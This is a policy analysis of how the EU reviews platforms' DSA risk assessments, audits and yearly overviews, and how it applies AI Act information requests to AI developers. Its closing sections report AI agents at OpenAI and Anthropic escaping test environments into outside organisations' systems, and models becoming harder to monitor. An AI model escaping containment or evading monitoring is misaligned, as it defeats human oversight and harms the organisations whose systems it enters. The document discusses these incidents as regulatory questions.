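Reviewers did find better examples. Almost half of the 40 risks Google identified across its services concerned how those services were designed and functioned. The Coordination Group singled out a passage in which Google acknowledged that YouTube's features might stimulate behavioural addiction in children. Google then listed measures that addressed this risk directly: reminders to take a break, bedtime reminders and switching off autoplay in the YouTube Kids app and on accounts that parents supervise. Readers can see how the features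 might cause harm and how the safeguards are meant to reduce it.

Even there, Google gave no evidence that the reminders worked. The Coordination Group also cited a test of a different YouTube risk by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The test simulated a 13-year-old in Ireland watching a video about eating disorders for the first time. One in three of the videos YouTube then recommended contained harmful eating disorder content. YouTube's panels directing people to crisis support appeared in only 2 of the 27 EU countries. Google could have described its safeguards clearly and still failed to apply them everywhere.

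### Consultation that leaves no trace

Recital 90 of the DSA calls on platforms to involve independent experts and the groups that their services affect. The Coordination Group and two allied networks represent nearly 200 organisations and researchers, and the group wrote that platforms had consulted none of them on the first assessments. Some had met platforms at two industry events, but the group did not consider the events suitable for detailed discussion and saw no sign of these participants' comments in the reports.

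The companies may still have consulted others. BSR, a human rights consultancy, and the accounting firm KPMG helped Google with its method, and Google listed its consultations in an annex. The Coordination Group also has an interest in being consulted. Even so, thorough consultation across the EU would be unlikely to miss every member of such a large network.

ECNL more usefully asked whether a reader can trace an outside comment to a change in the assessment. TikTok said it had taken part in RightsCon, a digital rights conference, but not what it had learned there. Facebook named topics it had received feedback on, such as the safety of women and minors, but did not describe the comments or its response. X listed a few civil society groups, but most of the contacts it listed were governments and law enforcement authorities.

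### Redaction

Before publication, campaigners worried that companies would black out much of the text. Albert found visible redactions in the reports from TikTok and X, but most of the others appeared complete. He suggested that the companies may have valued transparency, or may have written so little of substance that they had nothing to hide.

TikTok and X both redacted their reports, but X removed much more. Most of TikTok's redactions seemed to cover the signals it uses to detect abuse, which Bernard considered reasonable because abusers could exploit them. He also gave TikTok credit for sending regulators sensitive details instead of a document written for the public. X removed a list of the times it had taken crisis measures. It also blacked out the main results of limiting the reach of posts: how much less people saw them, how often users appealed and how often X reversed its decision.

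X's 2025 report included the recent figures for appeals and reversals on which X based its claim of 99% accuracy. Publishing them evidently did not endanger the service, which makes the earlier redaction look unnecessary. Without that redaction, outsiders might have noticed about a year sooner that the figures supported a much narrower claim than X was making.

### No template to follow

In the platforms' defence, nobody had told them what a good report should look like. Shortly before the first reports came out, Eder (2024) observed in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* that the DSA sets only broad standards for these assessments. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), which drew on reports from eight social media services, also noted the lack of official guidance on method. Apart from Meta's two services, each had taken a different approach.

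Several critics accept part of this defence. Bernard was not surprised that Meta had relied on its existing policies. Reich and Calabrese thought the lack of a template might even have revealed issues that a rigid form would have hidden. The defence is a good explanation for the differences in format and scoring, but a poor one for the neglect of design, because Article 34 names recommender systems among the factors every platform must consider.

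The newest reports provide some evidence that guidance can change what companies write. In July 2025 the Commission published detailed guidelines on protecting minors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their practices with these guidelines, which they had not done a year earlier. Snapchat added to its assessment the risks of children under 13 gaining access to the service and of criminals recruiting minors, both of which relate directly to what the Commission now expects.

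A company may not change its product even after receiving guidance. In its 2026 report, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. But a reviewer can at least see where Pornhub disagrees with the Commission and examine its reasons.

ECNL, the Knight Georgetown Institute and the two election studies all call for clearer Commission guidance on methods or data. That guidance would have to avoid pushing platforms to remove too much. The digital rights group EFF reported concerns that the DSA's loosely defined risks could lead to the removal of offensive but lawful content. Requiring companies to publish their error rates, including how often they wrongly remove posts, would carry less of that danger than setting targets for removals. Bernard suggested separate guidance for each platform,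 which may be feasible because there are so few.

### The evidence platforms keep back

Platforms have told campaigners that they publish so little evidence because much of the data is sensitive, either as trade secrets or because it could help people evade their safeguards. They also argue that the DSA does not explicitly require them to support their mitigation claims with additional data.

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group answered the first point with a long list of data that it thought companies could publish safely. For example, a platform could give auditors the exact weights its recommender system assigns to factors such as comments and viewing time, and tell the public only whether each factor's weight is in the top quarter, the bottom quarter or in between. Much of the other data the group requested, such as how many minors use a time limit, would reveal nothing about how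 to evade a safeguard.

The group's answer to the second point is weaker because it relies mainly on the DSA's general aim of creating a safe and trusted online environment, which does not amount to a duty to publish particular figures. Reich and Calabrese argued, more practically, that if a report does not contain enough information to judge whether a measure is effective, the Commission must send the company a request for information, and the report has not served its purpose.

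It is unclear whether the Commission receives a much fuller report than the public does. Albert could not tell whether companies had made cuts without marking them, and he asked the Commission to clarify. Reich and Calabrese understood that the public versions were very close to what the Commission had received. If they were right, the Commission's copies lacked the same evidence, though the Commission can ask for the supporting documents.

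### What changed after the first round

Everyone involved expected the first reports to be imperfect, and the Coordination Group called the process iterative and offered its criticism to help with the next attempt. The later reports show how much the platforms learned, but the first that could reflect this criticism were the 2025 assessments, due about five months after the reviews of March 2025. For the first group of platforms, the second yearly assessment was due in August 2024, three months before outsiders could read any report.

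ECNL compared the reports from all three years with its own earlier recommendations. The later ones were easier to read and better structured. Most of the first reports had no separate section on fundamental rights, but by the third round YouTube was the only one of the five services without one. Companies also acknowledged more often that a safeguard can do harm, for instance when automated moderation removes lawful posts. But ECNL found no rigorous analysis of that harm and no meaningful improvement in the content overall. Lack of space does not explain this, since even the shorter reports had about 90 pages.

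*From First to Second Iteration* was harsher about the reports published in November 2025. It rated five companies on a five-level scale, from "very weak" to "very strong", against four benchmarks: how well they analysed the design of their services, how broadly they understood public debate, whether they gave outsiders the evidence to assess their safeguards, and how openly they described their internal teams and consultations. Of the 20 ratings, 7 were "limited", 12 "weak" and 1 "very weak". Meta received the "very weak" rating, for the evidence that its safeguards worked, and the other four companies were rated "weak" on that benchmark.

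These ratings are the judgements of two campaign groups, which did not publish equivalent ratings for the first round. They show that the later reports were still poor by the groups' standards, but not whether they had improved slightly. The study praised X for acknowledging a wider range of risks than its competitors, including that people may stop expressing political views for fear of the consequences. It also credited LinkedIn with considering whether its design might make harm worse, though LinkedIn largely concluded that its professional character protected it.

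The 2026 reports, some of which had not appeared by the start of December, cover more new risks. Scott and Jahangir found that companies had treated AI mostly as an emerging threat in 2025 but now considered generative AI across all kinds of harm. Google added the risks that people might turn to AI when thinking about suicide and form unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

Some of the old weaknesses remain. X acknowledged that AI makes it cheaper to produce fake intimate images, but wrote mostly about images made elsewhere, although the Commission was already investigating images made with Grok on X. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this was all or only part of the AI-generated video on the service. ECNL had the same difficulty with TikTok's removal figures.

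### What readers of the public versions cannot know

Outside reviewers can show that a published report does not support a claim, but they cannot rule out that the company has support it did not publish. When TikTok gives a rating without reasons, its staff may have guessed, or they may have done a careful analysis that the company left out of the report. Article 34 requires the company to make a proper assessment, so the Commission needs to know which of these happened.

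A reviewer who rewards clear tables may also favour a company that writes good reports over one that manages risk well. Bernard welcomed X's decision to publish its full scores and explain its scale, but X's auditor, which could question the company, judged much of the underlying work inadequate.

Even a careful reader can't always tell why a report omits a risk. The company may never have thought of it, may have examined it and found it negligible, or may have covered it in a separate report before launching a new function. When the first reports came out, Albert did not know whether platforms would publish those separate reports.

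In many cases, the companies probably have the missing evidence. The Knight Georgetown Institute noted that Snap and Instagram already survey users about their experiences, and recommended that risk assessments draw on the results of product experiments. If a company has tested a version of its app without autoplay, it may know how much less time teenagers spent on it. Outsiders can only point out that the report omits the result, but the Commission can order the company to hand it over.

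## Using audits and yearly overviews

The Commission can consult two other reviews before it orders a company to hand over evidence. An independent auditor examines each very large platform's compliance with the DSA every year, and EU regulators publish a yearly overview of the risks that platforms report. The audit looks more promising because the auditor can see internal documents and systems that outside readers of the reports cannot.

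### How the audit works

The platform chooses and pays the auditor. Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, sets the independence rules and forbids the platform to hamper or unduly influence the audit. The auditor must attach its contract with the platform to the audit report, so outsiders can see the terms.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The auditor has to reach a separate conclusion on each duty with a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence, based on sufficient evidence. There are three possible conclusions:

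- **positive**, if the platform complied;
- **positive with comments**, if it complied but the auditor has remarks on the platform's own benchmarks or suggests improvements that would not change the conclusion;
- **negative**, if it did not comply.

An auditor who cannot reach that level of confidence must explain why. Auditors call this a disclaimer of opinion.

The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which is negative if even one conclusion is negative. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 16 of the 19 first-round audits (84%) were negative overall. Two had no overall opinion, and only Wikipedia did better. In the second round, 19 of 23 were negative. But only 11% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative in the first round, and 6% in the second. A reviewer therefore learns little from the overall opinion and should go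 straight to the conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in finding that results are improving, but anyone can check its counts against the published audits.

### What auditors concluded about risk assessments

Under the Commission's rules, an auditor must examine whether the platform appropriately identified its risks and judged their severity and probability, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most at risk. The auditor must also compare how the platform dealt with a risk before and after it introduced a mitigation measure. Audits that did all this would supply much of what campaigners and researchers found missing from the risk assessment reports.

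*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 of the first audits and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process, had linked its risks to mitigation measures and had paperwork that matched the DSA's formal requirements. Fourteen services received only positive conclusions on these requirements, with or without comments, and only X received any negative ones. Auditors gave disclaimers for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which the Commission was already investigating.

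The second round was similar. The table shows KPMG's figures for three duties on risk and, for comparison, one much more specific duty.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider design and other factors, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
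| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to appeal, Article 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Platforms are probably not much better at assessing threats to democracy than at sending notifications. An auditor can take a sample of reported posts and count how many people received a proper reply. There is no similar test for whether a platform has assessed its effect on elections well enough.

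Auditors were similarly cautious about new functions. Under the Commission's rules, they must check whether a platform correctly identified the functions likely to have a critical impact on risk, a question that is very difficult in the Grok case. In at least three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors commented on this duty. According to Albert, they recommended clearer internal policies and staff training, but did not suggest that any particular launch should have had its own assessment. Suggesting that would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

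Outsiders may be able to examine this question themselves. The European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act* says that platforms must also publish the assessments they made before launching new functions, together with the audit report for the same cycle.

### The missing benchmark

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) looked for the criteria that auditors had used and found very little. In its audit of Facebook, the accounting firm EY used the text of each DSA article as the criterion, sometimes adding Meta's own definition of a term. EY had agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. In its audit of YouTube, EY reported that it had inspected Google's criteria for scoring risks, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned them.

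He found that auditors were also reluctant to assess algorithms. EY stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. An auditor who gives no opinion on the design of a recommender system can hardly judge whether the platform has assessed its risks properly.

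The Commission's rules are partly responsible. They require auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform, including the benchmarks it uses to monitor its compliance. Holznagel reads this as covering only measurements, and argues that the auditor must still decide what the law requires. Otherwise the audit would test whether the platform complies with its own interpretation of the DSA.

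His reading makes for better audits, but the explanation that the European Commission published with the rules supports the opposite reading. Under that explanation, if a platform meets its own benchmarks and the auditor has remarks on those benchmarks, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". An auditor who follows this will rarely give a platform a negative conclusion for setting its standards too low. But the rules also require the auditor to examine whether the risk assessment was "appropriate", which is impossible without some standard that the platform did not write. The auditors therefore had enough legal basis to be stricter, but the Commission's explanation gave them an easy way to avoid it.

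KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) described many of the platforms' benchmarks as ambiguous or hard to audit. The Knight Georgetown Institute noted that the audit rules do not recommend standard definitions, methods or datasets, so each auditor took its own approach.

More detailed standards would not fix every problem with the audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, warns that rigid standards might not suit such different platforms. It mainly criticizes the auditors for using methods from financial auditing, in which they inspect documents, interview managers, watch a procedure and repeat it. These methods suit accounting controls that work the same way every day, but they are less well suited to recommender systems, which show different things to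 different users and change as users react.

The team wants auditors to create simulated users and record what the system shows them. It cites a study of the explanations TikTok gives users for recommending a video. The study used accounts that had never commented on anything, yet for 34% of the videos they saw, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would not have discovered that these were false.

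Auditors also struggled with much simpler matters than systemic risk. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) found significant challenges in how the 19 first-round audits verified platforms' transparency practices.

### Auditors who stopped where the Commission was investigating

The disclaimers for platforms under investigation follow guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms. In its Facebook audit, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the main duties on risk, because the Commission might hold contrary evidence that EY had not seen. EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully.

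Article 37 allows an auditor to leave out something it is unable to audit, provided it explains why. But Holznagel found no provision for skipping a duty because a regulator is looking at it. His objection is convincing, because an auditor can give an opinion on the evidence it has and the Commission is free to disagree later. Albert suspects that audit firms fear liability if the Commission contradicts them. Whatever the reason, the Commission gets no independent opinion on some of the platforms and duties that concern it most.

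X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the guidance and gave conclusions on X's risk assessment and mitigation even though the Commission was already investigating both. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not provide the document.

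FTI also criticised how X assessed its policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X had considered the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI expected it to consider also whether leaving the posts up created risk.

According to Albert, X declined to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation, unclear law and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Only one other service, AliExpress, changed auditors that year.

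X broke no rule by changing auditors, and it may have had reasons other than avoiding criticism. But a platform can apparently reject an auditor's findings and then hire a firm that it can expect to be less critical. The DSA only requires the platform to justify rejecting the findings, and any further consequence depends on the Commission.

The audits still have some value. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* judged them more useful on average than the risk assessments. They revealed some of the platforms' internal standards, such as Facebook counting 72 hours as "timely" for handling complaints and seven violations in a year as "frequently" posting clearly illegal content. FTI's discovery that X could not produce an assessment it claimed to have is even more useful to a regulator, because readers could not have learned this from the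 public report. The Commission can ask for the same document. A positive conclusion deserves much less weight, since it may mean only that the platform has a written procedure.

### The yearly overview

The second review covers all the platforms together. Article 35(2) of the DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for mitigating them. The Board, in which the national Digital Services Coordinators work with the Commission, published its first overview on 18 November 2025 and its second on 1 July 2026.

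For the second edition, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) used documents that 25 services had submitted between 17 February 2025 and 16 February 2026. It also used the platforms' advertising databases and content moderation figures, studies that regulators had commissioned, and contributions from researchers, campaign groups and national authorities. It included some risks that the platforms had not identified, where several independent experts had corroborated them.

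The Board worked from the published versions of the risk assessments and audits, so the overview can't fill the gaps that redaction leaves.

In its chapter on illegal products, for example, the Board lists items such as unsafe toys, weapons and counterfeit goods, describes factors that can increase the risk, and quotes from the reports of Booking.com, Apple's App Store and Temu. It does not comment on whether any of the three assessed the risk well. It also states that "nothing in this report should be interpreted as guidance" on complying with Articles 34 and 35, or as an evaluation of any platform's compliance. Although the DSA asks for best practices, the Board declined to call any measure "best" or even "good". It hopes to do so in future editions.

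Watolla examined the first overview in her April 2026 study for the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin and concluded that it was mostly a summary of what others had already published. She made three main criticisms:

- Readers could not trace most statements to a source. The Board might write that "several" platforms had reported a risk without naming them.
- The Board did not work out which risks were the most prominent or recurrent, or how they varied between services and countries. It arranged its chapter on risks in the same four groups as the DSA.
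- It listed mitigation measures without considering whether they were reasonable, proportionate or effective, and did not connect them to particular risks.

In the second edition, the Board still writes that "nearly all" platforms identified risks from illegal products. For someone reviewing a single platform, the most useful fact would be which ones did not. If most marketplaces report a risk and one leaves it out, that marketplace should have to explain why.

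Watolla also gave an example of how ratings might be compared. Before accounting for safeguards, Meta rated the risk from child sexual abuse material one tier lower on Instagram than on Facebook, while Pinterest rated illegal content as a medium risk on its own scale. The Board could have asked why Meta's ratings differ and whether Pinterest's "medium" is comparable to them.

One of her criticisms rests on a misreading. She wrote that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised and so neglected foreseeable ones. But in the sentence she quoted, the Board said the opposite, that the overview "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". The Board repeated this sentence in the second edition and explained the difference between a risk of harm and harm that has occurred.

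The second edition is a modest improvement. The Board now groups many mitigation measures by type of service, which makes it easier to compare marketplaces with each other, and gives special attention to protecting minors. But it still does not evaluate the measures. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* describes one measure from the first edition, automated systems that detect emojis used as code for drug sales. A platform without such a system could get the idea from the overview, but would not learn how many sales the system finds or how often it flags innocent posts.

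The Board had reasons for its restraint. It wrote both editions while the Commission was investigating several of the platforms, and a judgement in the overview could have complicated those cases. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, also pointed to political pressure, including US government accusations that the DSA amounts to censorship.

However, this restraint weakens the audits. The Commission's audit rules name the Board's overviews as a source that may give auditors reason to doubt a platform's information or comment on its benchmarks. The Board in turn uses the audits as a source for its overviews. So far neither the auditors nor the Board has defined what counts as an adequate risk assessment, and each can repeat the other's caution. The 2026 audits are the first in which auditors could have made much use of an overview, because the first edition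 came out only days before platforms published their second-round audits.

### What AI developers must submit to outside review

The Code of Practice also requires outside checks, but mainly of models. For the assessment behind a Model Report, a signatory must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, for instance by trying to get past its safeguards. This is closer to the testing that Solarova and colleagues want for platforms than to anything in the first DSA audits.

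A company can do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is if it can show that the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The second is if it searched early enough and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The Model Report has to include the evaluators' available reports or explain why there were none. A reviewer should read that explanation closely, because a company that started looking late may find that nobody is free.

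AI developers choose their outside evaluators, just as platforms choose their auditors. An evaluator's task is narrower than an auditor's. An evaluator may find that a model is good at planning cyberattacks without considering whether the company's Framework sets a sensible limit for that ability, or whether the company followed the Framework when it released the model. The AI Office can run its own evaluations, but they also test models.

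The public will also see less under the Code. Outsiders learned from published documents that X had rejected FTI's findings and then changed auditors. A signatory of the Code has to publish only summaries, not the evaluators' full reports, and the summary of a Model Report describes the results and safeguards in general terms. If a company ignored an evaluator's warning, the AI Office might be the only outsider able to notice.

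The Commission has started to provide more guidance on the Code than the Board has provided for platforms. On 28 October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of Commitment 8, the part of the Code on who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. According to the study, a company must assign four responsibilities and describe them in its Framework: overseeing the management of risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance about it.

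The study interprets the text with the usual legal methods, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with implementation priorities and a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities. With this checklist, a reviewer can compare a Framework with criteria the company did not write, which DSA auditors could not do in their first two rounds. But the checklist covers only how a company organises its work, so a company could assign every responsibility correctly and still accept far too much risk.

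Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, as the DSA does. The closest the Code comes to an audit of the Framework is the "assurance" responsibility. Someone in the company must check that its ways of assessing and mitigating risk are adequate and report to its leadership. An internal audit team can do this, with outside help where appropriate. The company also reassesses its Framework itself each year.

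OpenAI will have such an audit for ChatGPT. Under the audit rules, the first report is due about a year after the duties begin, around January 2028. The auditor will examine how OpenAI assessed the risks of ChatGPT as a search engine in the EU. The auditor will not have to check whether OpenAI followed its Framework when it released the models behind the service.

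## Asking for what the document leaves out

The Commission uses formal requests for information to get evidence that companies left out of their reports. It often sends these requests to many companies at once. *Commission sends requests for information to 17 Very Large Online Platforms* (European Commission, 2024) announced one such round on 18 January 2024.

### Simple requests and binding ones

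Under Article 67 of the DSA, the Commission can ask a company for information by sending a simple request or by adopting a decision that orders the company to answer. In either case, the Commission must state the purpose of the request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline.

The Commission cannot fine a company for ignoring a simple request, but it can then repeat the request as a decision. If the company misses the new deadline, the Commission can fine it and add periodic penalties until it replies.

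In a May 2024 announcement about X, the European Commission warned that it can impose fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even in response to a simple request. The fine is capped at 1% of annual turnover, the same ceiling TikTok faced over TikTok Lite, and Kroet put the periodic penalty for delay at up to 5% of average daily income. A company with a turnover of €10 billion a year could face a one-time fine of up to €100 million and a penalty of up to about €1.4 million for each day of delay.

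The Commission has to show that something is missing before it can fine a company for an incomplete answer, which is easier when the question asks for a specific fact. Almost any description would satisfy a request to describe a platform's safeguards, but if the Commission asks how many minors switched on a time limit in a given month, an answer without that number is clearly incomplete.

Article 67 also allows the Commission to question others who may know about a suspected breach, including a platform's auditors. For instance, the Commission could ask EY what evidence the firm had seen on Facebook's risk assessment before declining to give a conclusion.

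### The generative AI requests of March 2024

On 14 March 2024, the EU made the DSA requests closest to the AI Office's present work. The AI Act was not yet in force, and AP's *Europe asks Google, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms* explained that the EU was using the DSA and other existing laws to govern AI in the meantime.

The Commission wrote to two search engines, Bing and Google Search, and six social platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. It asked how they were reducing three risks linked to generative AI:

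- "hallucinations", in which an AI system gives false information;
- the viral spread of deepfakes;
- automated manipulation that could mislead voters.

According to The Decoder, the Commission also wanted the companies' internal documents on risk assessments and mitigation measures, covering subjects beyond elections, including illegal content. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA* linked the requests to Articles 34 and 35, so the Commission was asking whether the companies had met their duties to assess and mitigate risk.

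Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* reported that the companies had until 5 April to answer questions about elections and until 26 April to answer the rest. The European Parliament elections in June probably explain the earlier date. The companies had about three weeks for the first part and six for the second, whereas TikTok would get 24 hours that April to send a report it should already have written.

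The Commission followed up on the answers with more questions to at least two companies. In May it asked X for further information on generative AI and on the resources X devoted to content moderation, building on what X had already told it about reducing AI risks. X had been answering questions on generative AI for well over a year before people began using its chatbot Grok to undress others in photographs. The questions gave the Commission an early view of X's safeguards but did not prevent the harm.

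On 17 May the European Commission issued a binding demand for Microsoft to supply internal documents and data that Bing had not disclosed in its previous response. The Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) gives the deadline as 27 May and names two features, "Copilot in Bing" and "Image Creator by Designer". The Commission said it suspected Bing of breaching the DSA over risks linked to generative AI.

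It is unclear how badly Microsoft answered the first time. *EU Commission gives Microsoft 10 days to hand over Bing AI documents*, by the German news agency dpa, points out that the Commission's press release contradicted itself. One part suggested that Microsoft had sent nothing, and another that its answer was unsatisfactory. Microsoft told Kroet that it had been "fully cooperating" with what it called a voluntary request. The Commission's order for documents missing from a "previous response" suggests that Microsoft did reply but withheld its internal documents.

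The Commission took 64 days to follow its simple request to Microsoft with a binding one. The binding request was not a finding that Bing had broken the law, and Microsoft's documents did not become public, so outsiders can't tell whether Bing's assessment was poor or Microsoft was merely slow to hand over a good one.

### Dialogue before formal questions

Article 91 of the AI Act gives the Commission the corresponding power over AI developers. The Commission may request the documentation a provider must keep under the Act and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends the request.

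In practice the AI Office has relied on technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission calls them "a first tool of choice" and said it would, if anything, intensify them after August 2026.

This preference affects who receives a formal request. EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in an interview that the first requests would not go to all providers, because the Commission was already in very close dialogue with some of them (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that answers well in private may therefore never receive a formal request on the same subject.

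Informal discussion makes sense for technical matters because an engineer can explain in an hour why a test result looks odd, while a formal exchange of letters might take weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the approach before August as very cooperative, although his firm represents AI providers, which naturally prefer a friendly regulator.

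Informal answers are also weaker evidence, because the AI Act's fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information applies to formal requests. Under Article 101, that fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, three times as much as under the DSA. If an important safety claim rests only on what a company said in a dialogue, the AI Office would do well to ask for it again formally.

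The AI Office can also demand information from fewer parties, because Article 91 applies only to the provider, whereas Article 67 of the DSA extends to auditors and others. If a Model Report leaves out an outside evaluator's warning, the AI Office can use Article 91 to demand the evaluator's report from the provider, but not from the evaluator.

### The first AI requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information", the DSA's term for a request without a decision, but their contents were more complex than the title suggests. Euractiv describes an escalation process similar to the DSA's. If a company does not answer, the Commission can issue a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

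Virkkunen told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know:

- **Security.** How do developers protect their models and the buildings and equipment that house them, so that neither a person nor an AI system can steal a model?
- **External evaluation.** How much access do outside evaluators get, and what does the company do with safety recommendations from outside?
- **Monitoring of use.** How does the company watch what people do with a model after its release?
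- **Copyright.** How does the company comply with EU copyright rules?

The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the compulsory summary of their training data or had not replied to earlier, informal questions about copyright.

The other questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He thinks the requests showed that the AI Office expected companies to have prepared by then, for instance by drafting their documents and either signing the Code or finding another way to comply.

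The question about outside recommendations is particularly good because a developer has to say what it did with each one, not just list its meetings. ECNL had searched the platforms' reports for outside comments that had changed an assessment and found little sign of any.

The public knows less about these requests than about the DSA requests. In March 2024 the Commission named all eight services on the day it wrote to them. In August 2026 Virkkunen did not say which companies had received requests, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked them.

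The AI Office has also been collecting information from other people. It has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. A tip from an employee could show that a company's formal answer was incomplete, which the AI Office might never discover from the answer alone.

### Questions about the summer's incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. The OpenAI case involved Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and the Anthropic case involved three organisations. On 31 July, two days before enforcement began, senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*,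 2026).

Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) shows that the requests were public by 9 October.

That day Virkkunen met the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel then contributed questions of its own. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what the companies had to answer:

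1. In which cases, without exception, did models breach containment?
2. Did any of these cases affect the EU?
3. What has the company changed as a result in its risk assessment and in its safety and security practices?

The first question covers more than the incidents that prompted it. Experts on the panel had warned that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which also relied on Euronews. If a company leaves out a case, its answer could later count as incomplete information, even if the incident itself broke no rule.

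The third question is the most useful for judging a Framework. If a company's assessment treated an escape as very unlikely and one then happened, that is strong evidence that the assessment was wrong. The company might have overestimated its test environment, underestimated the model or missed warning signs. If it tightened its network settings but did not update its risk assessment, it would have to explain why its old estimate was still right.

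The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. An article from the news site Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), described the Commission's questions as requests for additional information, so they may have been a second round. The question about monitoring is relevant to future models because a safeguard that depends on staff following what a model is doing gets weaker as that becomes harder.

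Both companies have replied, but the Commission has not published their answers. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It also cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

### Whether the AI Act covers an escape during testing

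The incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission can act. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. He thinks its drafters never foresaw an agent escaping during a test, and that it would be a stretch to say such an escape puts the agent "into service".

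Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary from China, reaches a similar result through the Act's definitions. It explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and that a provider is someone who places a model on the market. If the model that escaped was never meant for release, it is debatable whether the duties on testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity ever applied to it.

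A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act in the testing phase, but that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The official gave Hugging Face as an example, since it operates worldwide and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has said the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents.

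The comparison makes a good case for what the law should cover, but it doesn't settle the law's current scope. The exemption depends on whether the model was on the market, not on where the damage occurred. Article 55 helps the Commission more, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The reference to development would have little effect if the law didn't apply before release. A company could reply that it only concerns how a released model was developed, and a court may have to decide.

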